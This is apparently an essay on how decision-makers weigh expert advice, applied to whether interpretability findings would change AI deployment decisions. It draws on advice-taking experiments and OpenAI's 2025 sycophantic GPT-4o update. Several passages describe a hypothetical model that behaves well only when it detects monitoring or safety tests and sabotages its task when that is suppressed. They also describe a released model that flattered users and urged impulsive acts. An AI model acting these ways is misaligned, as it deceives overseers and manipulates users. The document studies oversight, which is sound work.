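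In an experiment by Esponda and Vespa, people voted alongside computers on whether a ball was red or blue. Most people voted red because most of the balls were red. But a person's vote mattered only if the computers disagreed with each other, which happened only when the ball was blue, so blue was the better vote. Only about 15% of people chose it. When the instructions pointed out that a person's vote would count only if the computers disagreed, 54% voted blue.

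The new instructions changed neither the prize nor the odds, so the people who switched must have wanted to win all along and missed the case that mattered. Niederle and Vespa therefore treat such failures as mistakes. Help had a similar effect on Chan's participants. After a short tutorial took them through the two possible reasons for the label, the note raised the price they named by 23.7%. Someone who avoids an explanation to protect a bonus would have no reason to start wanting it once a tutorial had spelled out what it could reveal. Everyone named a price without the note first, so waning interest could explain some of the fall in the group without the tutorial, but the tutorial group worked in the same order and its price rose. However, the tutorial may have hinted at the expected answer.

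Overseers could make this mistake when they decide which analyses to pay for. Suppose a model passed all its safety tests with monitoring software on, and an executive then learns that a large customer will run it without monitoring. It now matters a great deal why the model passed. If it behaved well because it detected the monitoring, the results are weak evidence of how it will act for this customer. But the executive may feel they already know enough about the tests and the customer, and never ask why the model passed. If an analysis could perfectly answer whether the model is dangerous to deploy, the executive would not need to combine that answer with other information, but someone would still have to see a reason to request the analysis.

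### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Companies rarely describe how they weighed a warning before a release, but OpenAI did in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which discusses an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI rolled out the update on April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By April 27, OpenAI could see something was wrong, and the next day it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

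OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good before release. A small number of users tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product, and they seemed to like it. But some expert testers who had spent time talking to the model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

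By OpenAI's account, the company had to decide whether testers' subjective impressions alone were reason enough to withhold an update that had done well in evaluations and user tests. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

The evidence OpenAI discounted was people's judgement of the model's behaviour, not a finding about its internals. This evidence was far from perfect, because a feeling that something is off doesn't identify a danger. An accurate interpretability finding could have been much more specific. It could have shown, for instance, that the model represented what the user wanted to hear and chose its answer to match.

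The case fits the incentive view, because the company acted on evidence that customers liked the product, and acting on the testers' doubts would have delayed the update. It fits the discounting view equally well, because the people in charge had a favourable opinion of the update and gave too little weight to a dissenting one. They may even have been reasonable, given what they knew. The newsletter Interconnects says that the company had to check hundreds of signals before a release, and that relying on qualitative judgements feels risky when a model is hard to characterise.

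Telling these explanations apart would require knowing what the decision-makers believed when they launched the model. If they thought the testers were probably right and launched anyway, incentives would be the better explanation. If they thought the testers were probably wrong, the cause could have been discounting or a sensible reading of weak evidence. OpenAI's account suggests that they weren't convinced, but the company wrote it after the failure and had good reason to describe a misjudgement rather than a commercial choice.

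The account also describes evidence that was unlikely to stop a release, whether or not people believed it. OpenAI was already evaluating its models for hallucination and deception, but had used the results more to track progress than to block launches. After the rollback, it committed to blocking future launches over such problems, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good.

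## Whether an explanation raises the weight given to correct advice

The testers who doubted OpenAI's update could report only that something felt off. An interpretability team could give reasons, for example by showing which representations drive a dangerous behaviour. The four views differ on how much this would help. If people discount advice because they can't see the reasons for it, as Yaniv proposed, an overseer who sees the reasons should give a correct finding more weight. If people trust explanations too readily, the overseer should give more weight to any explained finding, whether or not it is correct. If discounting is a sensible response to an unproven source, reasons should help only when they let the overseer tell correct findings from incorrect ones. If incentives determine the deployment decision, a better explanation should have little effect on it.

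### Apartment prices from a visible model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the most direct test, a series of four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for, with help from a statistical model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and distance from the subway, and the same predicted price. For some people, the model used only two of the facts, the number of bathrooms and the floor area. For others, it used all eight. Half of each group also saw how the model calculated the price, such as the $350,000 it added for each bathroom and the $1,000 for each square foot. The other half saw only its predicted price.

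In the first experiment, 1,250 people, including a comparison group with no model, practised on 10 apartments and learned what each had sold for. They then saw 12 more. For each one, people with a model guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

People who saw the workings of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions, so they clearly understood it. But they did not follow those predictions significantly more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box, even though they said they were slightly more confident in the model. On ordinary apartments the model was more accurate than they were, so on average they would have done better to copy it.

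Seeing how the model calculated prices also made people worse at catching its mistakes. The model overpriced an invented one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. People who could see this figure stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same results for guessing the model's prices, following its advice and catching its mistakes.

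In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all 12 prices before they heard about the model, then saw its predictions and revised their estimates. The weight of advice did not differ significantly between the visible two-feature model and the opaque eight-feature one (p = 0.205). If the presentation made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear about one time in five. This result doesn't prove that showing the model's workings had no effect. The researchers made the first experiment large enough that they would probably detect a $50,000 difference in how closely people followed the model, but they could have missed a smaller one.

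The order of the questions mattered. In a pilot, people estimated each price just before seeing the model's prediction for it, and those with the visible two-feature model made first estimates that were already closer to the model's. They had apparently learned how much a bathroom was worth and used that in their own estimates. The weight of advice doesn't capture this influence because it measures only how far people move from their first answer. An overseer who has worked with an interpretability team for years might similarly learn what the team looks for and reach the right judgement before seeing the finding.

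### When a fuller account lowers reliance

Seeing the model's workings made an absurd price harder to spot, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected information overload, meaning that people busy reading numbers about the model did not look closely at the apartment. Another explanation is that a number on the screen may have swayed their estimates. In the first two experiments, people made their final estimate with their own guess of the model's prediction still on the screen. Those who saw the workings guessed the prediction well, so for the odd apartment they were looking at a number that was far too high. In the third experiment, the screen showed their own original estimate instead, and seeing the workings no longer made them significantly worse at correcting the model.

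The fourth experiment, with 800 people, tested the overload account. The researchers dropped the guessing step and showed half the participants a warning in red that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the model's workings still stayed closer to its inflated prices, so the guess on the screen can't have been the whole cause. With the warning, people corrected the model more, and seeing the workings made no significant difference. This fits the overload account, although a warning would also help people who had missed the odd layout for some other reason.

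For an overseer with perfect evidence, the more worrying result comes from the people who saw the workings of the eight-feature model, the fullest account anyone received. In the first two experiments, they strayed further from the model's predictions on ordinary apartments than the other groups did, and their own estimates were less accurate. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the rest. A plausible explanation is that the model lowered its price estimate for each additional room, which made statistical sense because the other features already captured the apartment's size, but could easily look like a mistake. A complete and correct account of a language model's internals would presumably contain many things that look like mistakes, so an executive who read all of it might trust it less than a one-line verdict.

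Professionals can struggle with such material too. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, asked 119 machine-learning practitioners questions about a dataset and a model trained on it. Those who relied on charts from standard interpretability tools spent about a fifth as long on the task as people without the tools, and their answers were 17% less accurate. Kaur and colleagues think these participants settled for an understanding that seemed good enough. Interactive tools, which the researchers had hoped would make people think harder, didn't help. Experience with machine learning didn't seem to help either, but people who were less confident and more sceptical tended to be more accurate. The study measured understanding, not how much weight people gave to advice, so it is mainly relevant to the specialists who would prepare a finding for the overseer.

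### Doctors with annotated scans

The apartment experiments, which date from 2018 to 2021, gave lay people explanations in the form of lists of numbers. Studies that gave doctors explanations as marks on a medical image have had more encouraging results.

In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave 223 physicians in the United States and Canada a set of chest X-rays, each with a proposed diagnosis. The diagnosis was always correct, but the physicians learned only that the adviser performed on par with experts in the field. Because the advice was never wrong, the study comes close to a test of perfect evidence, and the physicians' accuracy was the share of the advice they accepted.

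On some of the X-rays, arrows pointed to the area that had led to the diagnosis. The arrows raised acceptance by 5.7% among doctors in internal and emergency medicine, who often read X-rays but have little formal training in reading them. The increase among radiologists was 3.4%, which was not statistically significant. Explanations may therefore help non-specialists most, but the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. The radiologists also had little room to improve. With arrows and a diagnosis they believed came from an AI, they accepted the correct answer 95% of the time, compared with 87% for the other doctors. On the hardest case, the arrows also seemed to help radiologists considerably.

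Even when the advice was always right and the image showed the reason for it, the non-specialists rejected about one diagnosis in eight. They rated the annotated advice more highly, but the arrows made them hardly any more confident in their own conclusions.

A later experiment on brain haemorrhages used an AI that was sometimes wrong, so the harm from ignoring correct advice can be compared with the harm from following wrong advice. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) had 125 radiologists, other physicians and medical trainees look for bleeding in 50 head CT scans. Participants read every scan in three separate sessions, once alone, once with the AI's verdict, and once with the verdict and annotations on the scan. The researchers could therefore compare how the same person read the same scan with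 and without an explanation.

Rejecting correct advice harmed performance more than accepting wrong advice, and it was associated with high uncertainty. Annotations reduced these rejections and improved performance, particularly in difficult cases where the patient was bleeding. This is the clearest evidence that an explanation can make people use correct advice they would otherwise have rejected. But some underreliance remained, and the researchers concluded that current explanation methods would not be enough to address it.

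### Written explanations

Overseers are more likely to receive explanations as text than as arrows. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess a language model's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites, such as the claim that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. One group read the model's reasons for its verdict, another read why the model was more or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict and the model's certainty as a percentage. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

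The three groups used correct verdicts 76%, 71% and 73% of the time. The type of explanation did not significantly affect how often people used a verdict, whether it was right or wrong. Overall, people turned down about a quarter of the correct verdicts, although asking for more research is milder than rejecting a verdict outright.

The model had based each verdict on two documents, which participants could open in the same window, and 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. They reported relying on the documents in 68% of their decisions, more than on the explanation or anything else. Warren and colleagues suspect that the documents made up for differences between the explanations. Because everyone had access to the documents, the experiment can't show how the explanations would have performed on their own. It does suggest that written reasons replace some of the checking,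 because 83% of the participants who got no reasons opened all the documents, compared with 55–57% of those who got reasons.

Lay people in a study of skin conditions had nothing comparable to check. In the first part of *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 623 members of the public looked at photographs of moles and judged whether each was a melanoma. An AI gave its prediction with one of several kinds of explanation. The table shows how the AI's help changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

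| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map of the important areas | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images with the same label | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation from a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The order is the same in both columns. Whatever made people accept more of the correct predictions also made them accept more of the wrong ones, as the overtrust view predicts. The quality of the text didn't seem to matter much. When the AI was right, the advantage of written explanations over heat maps and similar images was larger among explanations that dermatologists had rated as poor.

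In the second part of the study, 153 primary care physicians had to name the condition in a photograph. Their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time without help and about 33% of the time with the AI. With the AI, the correct answer was among their top three choices about 60% of the time, but the AI itself was right in about 79% of cases. The doctors must often have seen a correct suggestion and then ranked it below something else or left it out.

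Written explanations did not narrow this gap. The physicians gained 25.8 percentage points from the prediction alone and 17.7 from the prediction with a written explanation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Wrong suggestions barely affected the physicians, which Xu and colleagues emphasise as a sign of resilience, but people who are right 11.5% of the time have very little accuracy to lose. Better evidence of the physicians' resilience is that medical students doing the same task were more likely to defer to the AI.

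Most of these experiments don't account for what people believed beforehand, so it is hard to say how much they should have relied on the model. Skirzynski, Glassman and Ustun (2024), in *On Interpretability and Overreliance*, controlled for prior beliefs and calculated how much a rational person would have relied on the model given the available information. They found that interpretable models could lead people to rely on them more than this, and that the amount of overreliance varied between models that most researchers would consider equally interpretable.

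The same researchers also showed people one model in two logically equivalent forms, according to *What do we even know about interpretability?* by Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman. One version was a set of rules, and meeting all the conditions of any one rule gave a positive answer. The other version added up points. People relied more on the points version and made more serious errors with it. When the researchers replaced the whole-number points with fractions, which made the model look more complicated, people behaved much as they had with the rules.

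This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people weigh the reasons they receive, since the reasons were identical. In the apartment experiments, by contrast, people did not follow the visible two-feature model significantly more closely than the opaque eight-feature one. The simplicity of the two-feature model may have increased people's trust, but, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues mention, they may also have trusted it less because it ignored six facts they could see.

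### Whether the reader can check the explanation

An explanation can lead people to give a finding more weight just by being persuasive, as GPT-4o's explanations did with the medical students choosing medicines. It can also do so by passing a check that a wrong explanation would probably fail, which, unlike persuasiveness, is a good reason to believe the finding.

Take the overseer who should move from 5% to 32% after an alarm, believing that the tool flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. Now suppose the team explains the alarm, and the overseer examines the explanation. If it would hold up 90% of the time for correct alarms and 20% of the time for false ones, an explanation that holds up should raise the estimate to

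(0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.2) ≈ 0.68

The right weight for the alarm has risen from 0.29 to 0.66, which is enough to stop the release if the threshold is 50%. But if the overseer can't tell good explanations from bad ones, so that both pass the check equally often, the estimate should stay at 32% however convincing the explanation sounds. One correct alarm in ten would also fail the check, and in those cases the overseer's estimate would drop to about 6%.

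This explains much of the disagreement between the experiments. A doctor who sees an arrow on a scan can look at the spot and judge whether there is blood. The people who read about moles couldn't check the explanation this way, because a sentence about an irregular border sounds equally reasonable for a melanoma and for an odd-looking harmless mole. *Fool Me Once?* offers a more direct comparison because all its participants read chest X-rays. It found that text explanations made doctors and medical students rely on the AI too much, but that text was most useful when it came with a map showing which parts of the image it referred to.

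Expertise determines whether a reader can check an explanation. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu told Zewe that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and test the AI's explanation against their training, while non-experts may use the same explanation to form an opinion. If so, experts should resist bad explanations, but they could still benefit from good ones. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists were more accurate with explanations than with predictions alone, and those with more experience benefited about as much as the rest.

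People also have to make the effort to use an explanation, and Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that they choose whether to do so. In the fact-checking study, the documents were one click away and most people read them, but in earlier studies that gave links to outside sources, only 10–28% of people followed the links. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, 19 intensive-care doctors looked longer at an AI's recommendation when it was unsafe, but they didn't look noticeably longer at the explanation, which was supposed to help them reject it. There was no relation between how useful they said the explanations were and how much they looked at them, so an overseer who says an interpretability briefing was very helpful may not have examined it.

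The apartment experiments also differ from the medical ones in what people could learn from the explanation. An arrow gives the doctor information about the patient by showing where to look. Participants who saw the figure of $350,000 per bathroom learned something about the model, but nothing about the apartment that they couldn't already see, and not why a bathroom should be worth that much. The experiments are therefore a weaker test of Yaniv's account than they first appear, because participants saw how the adviser reached its answer but not why the answer was right.

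### What a finding about a model's internals resembles

In a deployment decision, people are judging the model itself, so a finding that a particular representation drives a dangerous behaviour is information about the case. In this respect it is more like an arrow on a scan than the list of coefficients in the apartment experiments. The coefficients also described a model, but that model was the adviser, and people were judging the apartment.

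Most overseers can't read interpretability evidence themselves. If a researcher points to a pattern in a model's internal activity, an executive sees only numbers and has to take the researcher's word for what they mean. In this respect, the executive is closer to the lay people with the moles than to the radiologists. A fluent explanation might well persuade the executive, but it would be just as persuasive if the finding were false.

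Jingyi Sun's 2026 doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, which includes the fact-checking experiment as a chapter, distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness from its plausibility and usefulness. An explanation is plausible if people find it coherent and understandable, and useful if it helps them with their task. Perfect evidence is correct by stipulation, but it could still baffle the person who has to act on it or give them no practical help. The eight-feature price model had this problem. Its visible coefficients described exactly how it worked, but the people who saw them followed it least.

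An interpretability team can make some findings checkable by linking them to behaviour. Suppose the team reports that a model behaves well in safety tests only because it recognises them as tests. The overseer can't inspect the model's internal representation of being tested, but the team can suppress it and rerun the tests while the overseer watches. If the model now sabotages its task, the overseer can see that something is wrong without training in interpretability. The experiment with the capital of Texas used the same principle. A false finding would be much less likely to produce the predicted change, though the demonstration isn't conclusive because interfering with a model's internals can also disrupt it in unrelated ways.

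Explanations work better for alarms than for all-clears. In the X-ray experiment, the one healthy patient's image had no arrows because there was nothing to point at, and the researchers had to leave that case out of the analysis. In the brain-haemorrhage study, annotations helped mainly when there was bleeding to annotate. A team that has found nothing dangerous in a model also has nothing to point at. It can describe where it looked, but the overseer would have to judge whether the search was thorough. The overseer who starts with a 30% risk estimate and has a 10% threshold must give an all-clear a weight above 0.67 before releasing a safe model, so explanations may help least with all-clears, where they are most needed.

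None of these experiments used a finding about a language model's internals, and none let participants ask another specialist whether the explanation made sense, as an executive probably would first. The radiologists had to rely on their own reading of the images, and the fact-checkers had five minutes per claim. With more time, an overseer who couldn't check the evidence personally could have a specialist check it. The weight the overseer gave the finding would then depend on how much they trusted the specialist's judgement.

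## How source credibility and task framing change the weight given to advice

An overseer who leaves the checking to a specialist has to decide how far to trust that specialist, often knowing little more than their job title and reputation. People in advice experiments face a similar problem, and they give the same advice more or less weight depending on who they think produced it and perhaps on what kind of question they think they are answering.

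### What people have heard about the adviser

Bailey and colleagues sorted the results in their meta-analysis by what the judges had heard about the adviser. The average weight given to advice was 0.32 when the description suggested low quality (e.g. "novice"), 0.37 when it was neutral (e.g. "another participant") and 0.48 when it suggested high quality (e.g. "expert").

The table applies these weights to an overseer who initially puts the chance of danger at 5% and receives a correct alarm, and to one who initially puts it at 30% and receives a correct all-clear.

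| What the overseer has heard about the source | Weight | After the alarm | After the all-clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests poor advice | 0.32 | 35% | 20% |
| Neutral | 0.37 | 40% | 19% |
| Suggests good advice | 0.48 | 51% | 16% |

A good reputation is just enough to make an overseer with a 50% deployment threshold heed the alarm and stop the dangerous model, but not enough to make one with a 10% threshold release the safe model after an all-clear. The weight of 0.48 may be too high. When Bailey and colleagues adjusted for studies that seemed to be missing from the literature, it fell to 0.41, which would leave the first overseer at 44%, below the 50% threshold. But a second check found no significant bias.

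Even 0.48 is low for an expert, since 0.5 is the benchmark for an adviser who is only as good as the judge.

Bailey and colleagues' meta-analysis shows that an adviser's description affects how much weight people give to advice, but it does not show that the adviser's actual accuracy has no effect. The researchers conclude that perceived quality independently predicted weight and that accuracy did not. If so, people would give little extra weight to a tool they had never heard of, even if it were perfectly accurate. However, accuracy did predict weight when the researchers looked at it alone. They left it out of the analysis that compared the predictors with each other because they could code it for only 35% of the results.

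People also treated unknown advisers much like bad ones, giving their advice weights of 0.37 and 0.32 respectively. The analysis that compared predictors found a difference between the two (p = 0.037), but Bailey and colleagues treat them as equivalent in their discussion. A new interpretability tool might therefore start with barely more influence than one people expect to be poor.

### How a source earns its reputation

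Yaniv and Kleinberger argued that people form a view of an adviser over repeated encounters, and that bad advice affects this view more than good advice does. In Bailey and colleagues' summary, they attribute this to risk aversion. People worry more that an average adviser will be wrong this time than they hope the adviser will be right, so they treat average advisers much like bad ones.

Errors also count more for a purely statistical reason. Suppose an overseer thinks a tool is either 90% or 60% accurate. A correct finding is 1.5 times as likely from the better tool (0.9/0.6), so it multiplies the odds that this is the better tool by 1.5. An error is four times as likely from the worse tool (0.4/0.1), so it divides those odds by four. The tool would therefore need three or four correct findings to make up for one error, even if the overseer had no aversion to risk.

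A perfect tool would never lose credibility this way. If the overseer initially thought the two possibilities equally likely, ten correct findings in a row would make them 98% confident that the tool was the better one.

Correct findings build an interpretability tool's credibility only if the overseer learns that they were correct, which often won't happen. If an alarm stops a release, people in the company see the delay but not the harm it prevented. Suppose the company releases the model anyway, and the danger arises only in rare circumstances. If nothing goes wrong for six months, executives may conclude that the alarm was false, and the tool would lose credibility for a correct finding. A false all-clear can also look correct for a long time.

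Until an interpretability tool has a record that people can check, its reputation will depend mostly on what others say about it. Bailey and colleagues pooled experiments that usually conveyed an adviser's quality the same way, and they warn that such first impressions are unreliable. People may therefore give too little weight to good advice from an unknown source.

### Whether the advice comes from a machine

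An interpretability finding combines a tool's output with researchers' interpretation of it. The researchers could therefore present the same finding to an overseer as something the tool detected or something they believe. Psychologists have tested whether such labels matter by giving participants the same advice and changing only its stated source.

In the first experiment in *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph. They then all saw an estimate of 163 pounds, the average guess from an earlier study. Some read that it was the average estimate of earlier participants, and others read that an algorithm had calculated it from such estimates. Both descriptions were true, since taking an average is a simple algorithm. People gave the estimate a weight of 0.30 when they thought it came from other people and 0.45 when they thought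 it came from an algorithm.

Logg and colleagues found the same preference, which they call algorithm appreciation, when people forecast the chart positions of songs and when they predicted how attractive one person would find another. The team also asked 119 researchers in their field to predict the results of the attraction experiment, but on average the researchers expected people to give the algorithm less weight.

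More recently, Kumar, Tham and Steyvers, in *Seeing Things Differently*, had 275 people estimate how many objects were in a jar. Participants then saw an earlier participant's estimate, which the researchers attributed to either a person or an AI. The table shows the average weights from both sets of experiments.

| Task | Weight when the source was "human" | Weight when it was an "algorithm" or "AI" |
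|---|---|---|
| Guessing weight from a photograph | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| The same task, with people recruited at a university | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Forecasting songs' chart positions | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Predicting romantic attraction | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Counting objects in a jar | 0.38–0.39 | 0.46–0.49 |

These differences are large compared with the effect of explaining how an adviser works. In the apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, such explanations made no meaningful difference to how much weight people gave the advice. An interpretability team might gain more influence by attributing a finding to its tool than by describing how the tool works.

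People still discounted the advice when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm. The man in the photograph weighed 164 pounds, so the advice was off by only one pound, and people should have adopted it almost completely. On average, they moved at most halfway toward it. If an overseer starts with a 5% estimate that a model is dangerous, giving a correct alarm a weight of 0.45 instead of 0.30 raises the final estimate from 34% to 48%. The overseer still deploys the dangerous model if the threshold for withholding it is 50%.

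Source labels don't always matter either. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) asked 1,269 people whether it would be right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Participants first read advice for or against pushing him, attributed to either ChatGPT or a "moral advisor". The table shows how many then thought pushing him was right.

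| Source and form of the advice | After advice to push | After advice not to push |
|---|---|---|
| Moral advisor, with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, without an argument | 78% | 19% |
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without an argument | 77% | 23% |

The advice had a strong effect, but neither its source nor the presence of an argument made a significant difference. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people facing a dilemma welcome any advice that relieves them of it, and justify their judgement afterwards. An overseer torn between an expensive delay and a small chance of disaster might welcome a recommendation for the same reason, but one who already favours a release is not looking for relief. The experiment can't show how people respond to advice they disagree with, because the researchers did not ask participants for their opinions beforehand.

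### An adviser with a better view

Kumar and colleagues also tested whether people give more weight to an adviser who has better information. Participants saw the jar from one angle and often learned that the adviser had seen it from another. The angle mattered because cylinders were easiest to count from above and flat disks from the side.

In a separate test, 200 people chose which of two views would give the better estimate, and their choices largely matched the views that had produced smaller errors. Participants gave advice more weight when the adviser had the better view, whether they thought the adviser was a person or an AI. But they still gave it less weight than would have minimised their errors. This comparison is a little harsh, because Kumar and colleagues calculated the best weight for each jar from its true contents, which the participants couldn't know.

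An interpretability team also has a view of the model that the overseer lacks. Executives who have seen only behavioural tests may not realise that a model could pass them because it recognises them as tests. If the team explains that its tool can distinguish this model from a safe one and the tests can't, the overseer has a specific reason to defer to the team. People in the jar experiment could use this kind of reason without knowing anything about the adviser's skill. However, they could easily picture the other view of the jar, while few executives can picture a model's internal activity.

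### After people see a machine make mistakes

The best-known research on machine advice seems to contradict algorithm appreciation. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies with 2,367 people in total. In the first, participants acted as business school admissions officers and predicted how successful real students had been compared with their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same information.

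Before the main task, some participants made 15 predictions and learned how well they had done, some saw the model's results for 15 students, some did both, and the rest did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own predictions or the model's for ten more students.

People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's on the student task, and 90–97% larger in two studies in which people ranked American states by their number of airline passengers. But people who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't. Across the five studies, 741 people saw both the model's results and a human's. As a group, these 741 people were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them had seen it do better.

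Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to how people respond to mistakes. In the first study, people who hadn't seen the model's results rated their confidence in it at 3.0 to 3.2 out of 5, compared with 2.5 to 2.6 among those who had. Seeing human predictions go wrong did not consistently lower confidence in humans, even though the human errors were larger. But most people who were equally confident in the model and the human still bet on the human, so confidence doesn't explain everything.

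Logg and colleagues point out two differences that help reconcile the findings. First, their participants never saw the algorithm make a mistake. The control groups in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues hadn't seen any mistakes either, and they chose the model more often than the human. The two sets of experiments therefore agree about how people treat an algorithm whose performance they haven't seen.

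Second, people's preference for an algorithm depends on whose judgement is the alternative. Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task with 403 people and found that the preference was weaker when the alternative was their own estimate rather than a stranger's. But this can't account for algorithm aversion by itself. In the last study by Dietvorst and colleagues, people chose between the model and a stranger, and seeing the model's results still made them less likely to choose the model.

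Dietvorst and colleagues accept that people would presumably favour an algorithm that they had seen get everything exactly right. But overseers could still show algorithm aversion towards a perfect interpretability tool if they mistook its correct findings for errors, as they might after an alarm about a model that then behaved well for months. They might also hold the errors of earlier tools against it. Overseers also weigh its findings against their own opinion of the model, and people favour algorithms least when the alternative is their own judgment.

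Presenting a finding as the tool's output may therefore add to its weight before anyone has seen the tool err. After an error, or something that looks like one, the label may reduce the finding's weight, because the overseer may forgive a machine less readily than they would a team of people.

### Advisers who share a person's reasons

People may also trust advisers who seem to care about the same things they do. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) separated agreement with an adviser's decision from agreement with its reasons. They gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values, then presented them with eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to accept a better-paid job at a company with questionable ethics. For each dilemma, participants compared three AI advisers and chose which they would want to ask about a similar decision.

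| Adviser's recommendation | Adviser's reasons | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| The option the person's values favoured | The person's own values | 31% |
| The option the person's values favoured | A competing value | 29% |
| The other option | The person's own values | 40% |

The most popular adviser used a person's own values to argue for the option those values seemed to count against. For instance, it might tell someone who cared deeply about a friend to skip the friend's birthday party, because the friendship would last longer if they didn't overextend themselves. When two advisers both recommended the option that fitted the person's values, sharing the person's reasons made no detectable difference to their popularity.

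So people did not simply choose the adviser that agreed with them most, which is mildly encouraging for an interpretability team with unwelcome news. An executive who cares most about keeping customers might be more willing to consult a team that explains how the danger would drive customers away than one that talks only about duty to the public.

However, Park and colleagues measured which adviser people wanted to consult, not whether the advice changed their minds. They also inferred which option each participant favoured from a questionnaire instead of asking what they would do, so the most popular adviser may sometimes have recommended what the person already wanted. That adviser lost its advantage when people considered using the same advisers for new tasks. For those tasks, people chose no adviser 12% of the time when the adviser would only give advice, and 38% of the time when it would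 act for them. An overseer may therefore be willing to consult a tool but reluctant to let it block a release automatically.

### Objective and subjective questions

The kind of question also seems to affect how much weight people give advice. Bailey and colleagues found that people who knew nothing about the adviser's quality moved 35% of the way towards advice on objective questions, such as the distance between two cities. They moved 55% of the way on subjective or uncertain questions, such as future coffee sales or how good a doctor is. After a correct alarm, the overseer who starts at 5% would move to 38% at the first rate and 57% at the second, so only the second would cross a 50% threshold.

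Bailey and colleagues offer several possible explanations. People may feel an adviser is likely to know more than they do about an uncertain question. On a subjective question, they may think the right answer partly depends on what others think, or they may simply want to get along. The type of question did not predict how much weight people gave advice when they had heard that the adviser was good or bad, so it may matter mainly for tools without a reputation.

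The comparison is also between different experiments. Nobody described the same question as objective to one group and subjective to another, and questions about coffee sales and questions about distances differ in many ways.

The effect may be reversed for machine advice. Park and colleagues cite research by Castelo and colleagues (2019) as evidence that people may be less willing to rely on algorithms for subjective tasks. This doesn't have to conflict with the meta-analysis, because people could welcome advice on subjective questions but think machines are poorly suited to giving it.

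The experiments by Logg and colleagues don't fit either pattern well. The researchers chose romantic attraction as the most subjective topic they could think of, and people still gave the algorithm's advice more weight than advice from other people. People also didn't rely on advice more when judging attraction than when estimating the man's weight, which is what the meta-analysis would suggest. The weight given to the algorithm's advice was 0.38 for attraction and 0.45 for the man's weight, compared with 0.26 and 0.30 for advice from other people. These comparisons are between different groups of participants, so they don't rule out an effect of subjectivity, but they suggest that any effect isn't strong or simple.

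A deployment decision includes both kinds of question. Whether a model recognises safety tests is a factual question, even if it is hard to answer, while whether its remaining risks are acceptable depends partly on values. If the meta-analysis is right, an overseer with no opinion of the team would give its advice more weight on the second question than on the first. If Castelo and colleagues are right, the team should present that advice as its own judgement rather than a tool's output. The team also has to be honest that interpretability evidence is mostly about the first question.

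Framing can affect whether people look at the evidence at all. In the lending experiment, Chan influenced whether people looked at the explanations by describing them as purely financial.

### Alarms and all-clears in a hospital

Most of these experiments used estimates, which aren't good or bad news. An interpretability finding is either an alarm or an all-clear, and overseers may treat the two differently. The closest evidence comes from medical practice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists in one hospital system before and after it introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs, which can be fatal without treatment. The study covered more than 117,000 scans.

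When the AI found a clot, it displayed a bright orange alert and a heat map of the suspicious area. Radiologists agreed with 84% of these alerts, and with 97% of the results in which the AI found no clot.

Base rates could explain this apparent bias against alarms. About one scan in ten showed a clot. Out of every 1,000 scans, the AI raised about 106 alarms, and the radiologists rejected 17 of them. It gave about 894 all-clears, and they overruled 16. They disagreed with the AI almost equally often in each direction, but there were far fewer alarms than all-clears, so they rejected a much larger share of the alarms.

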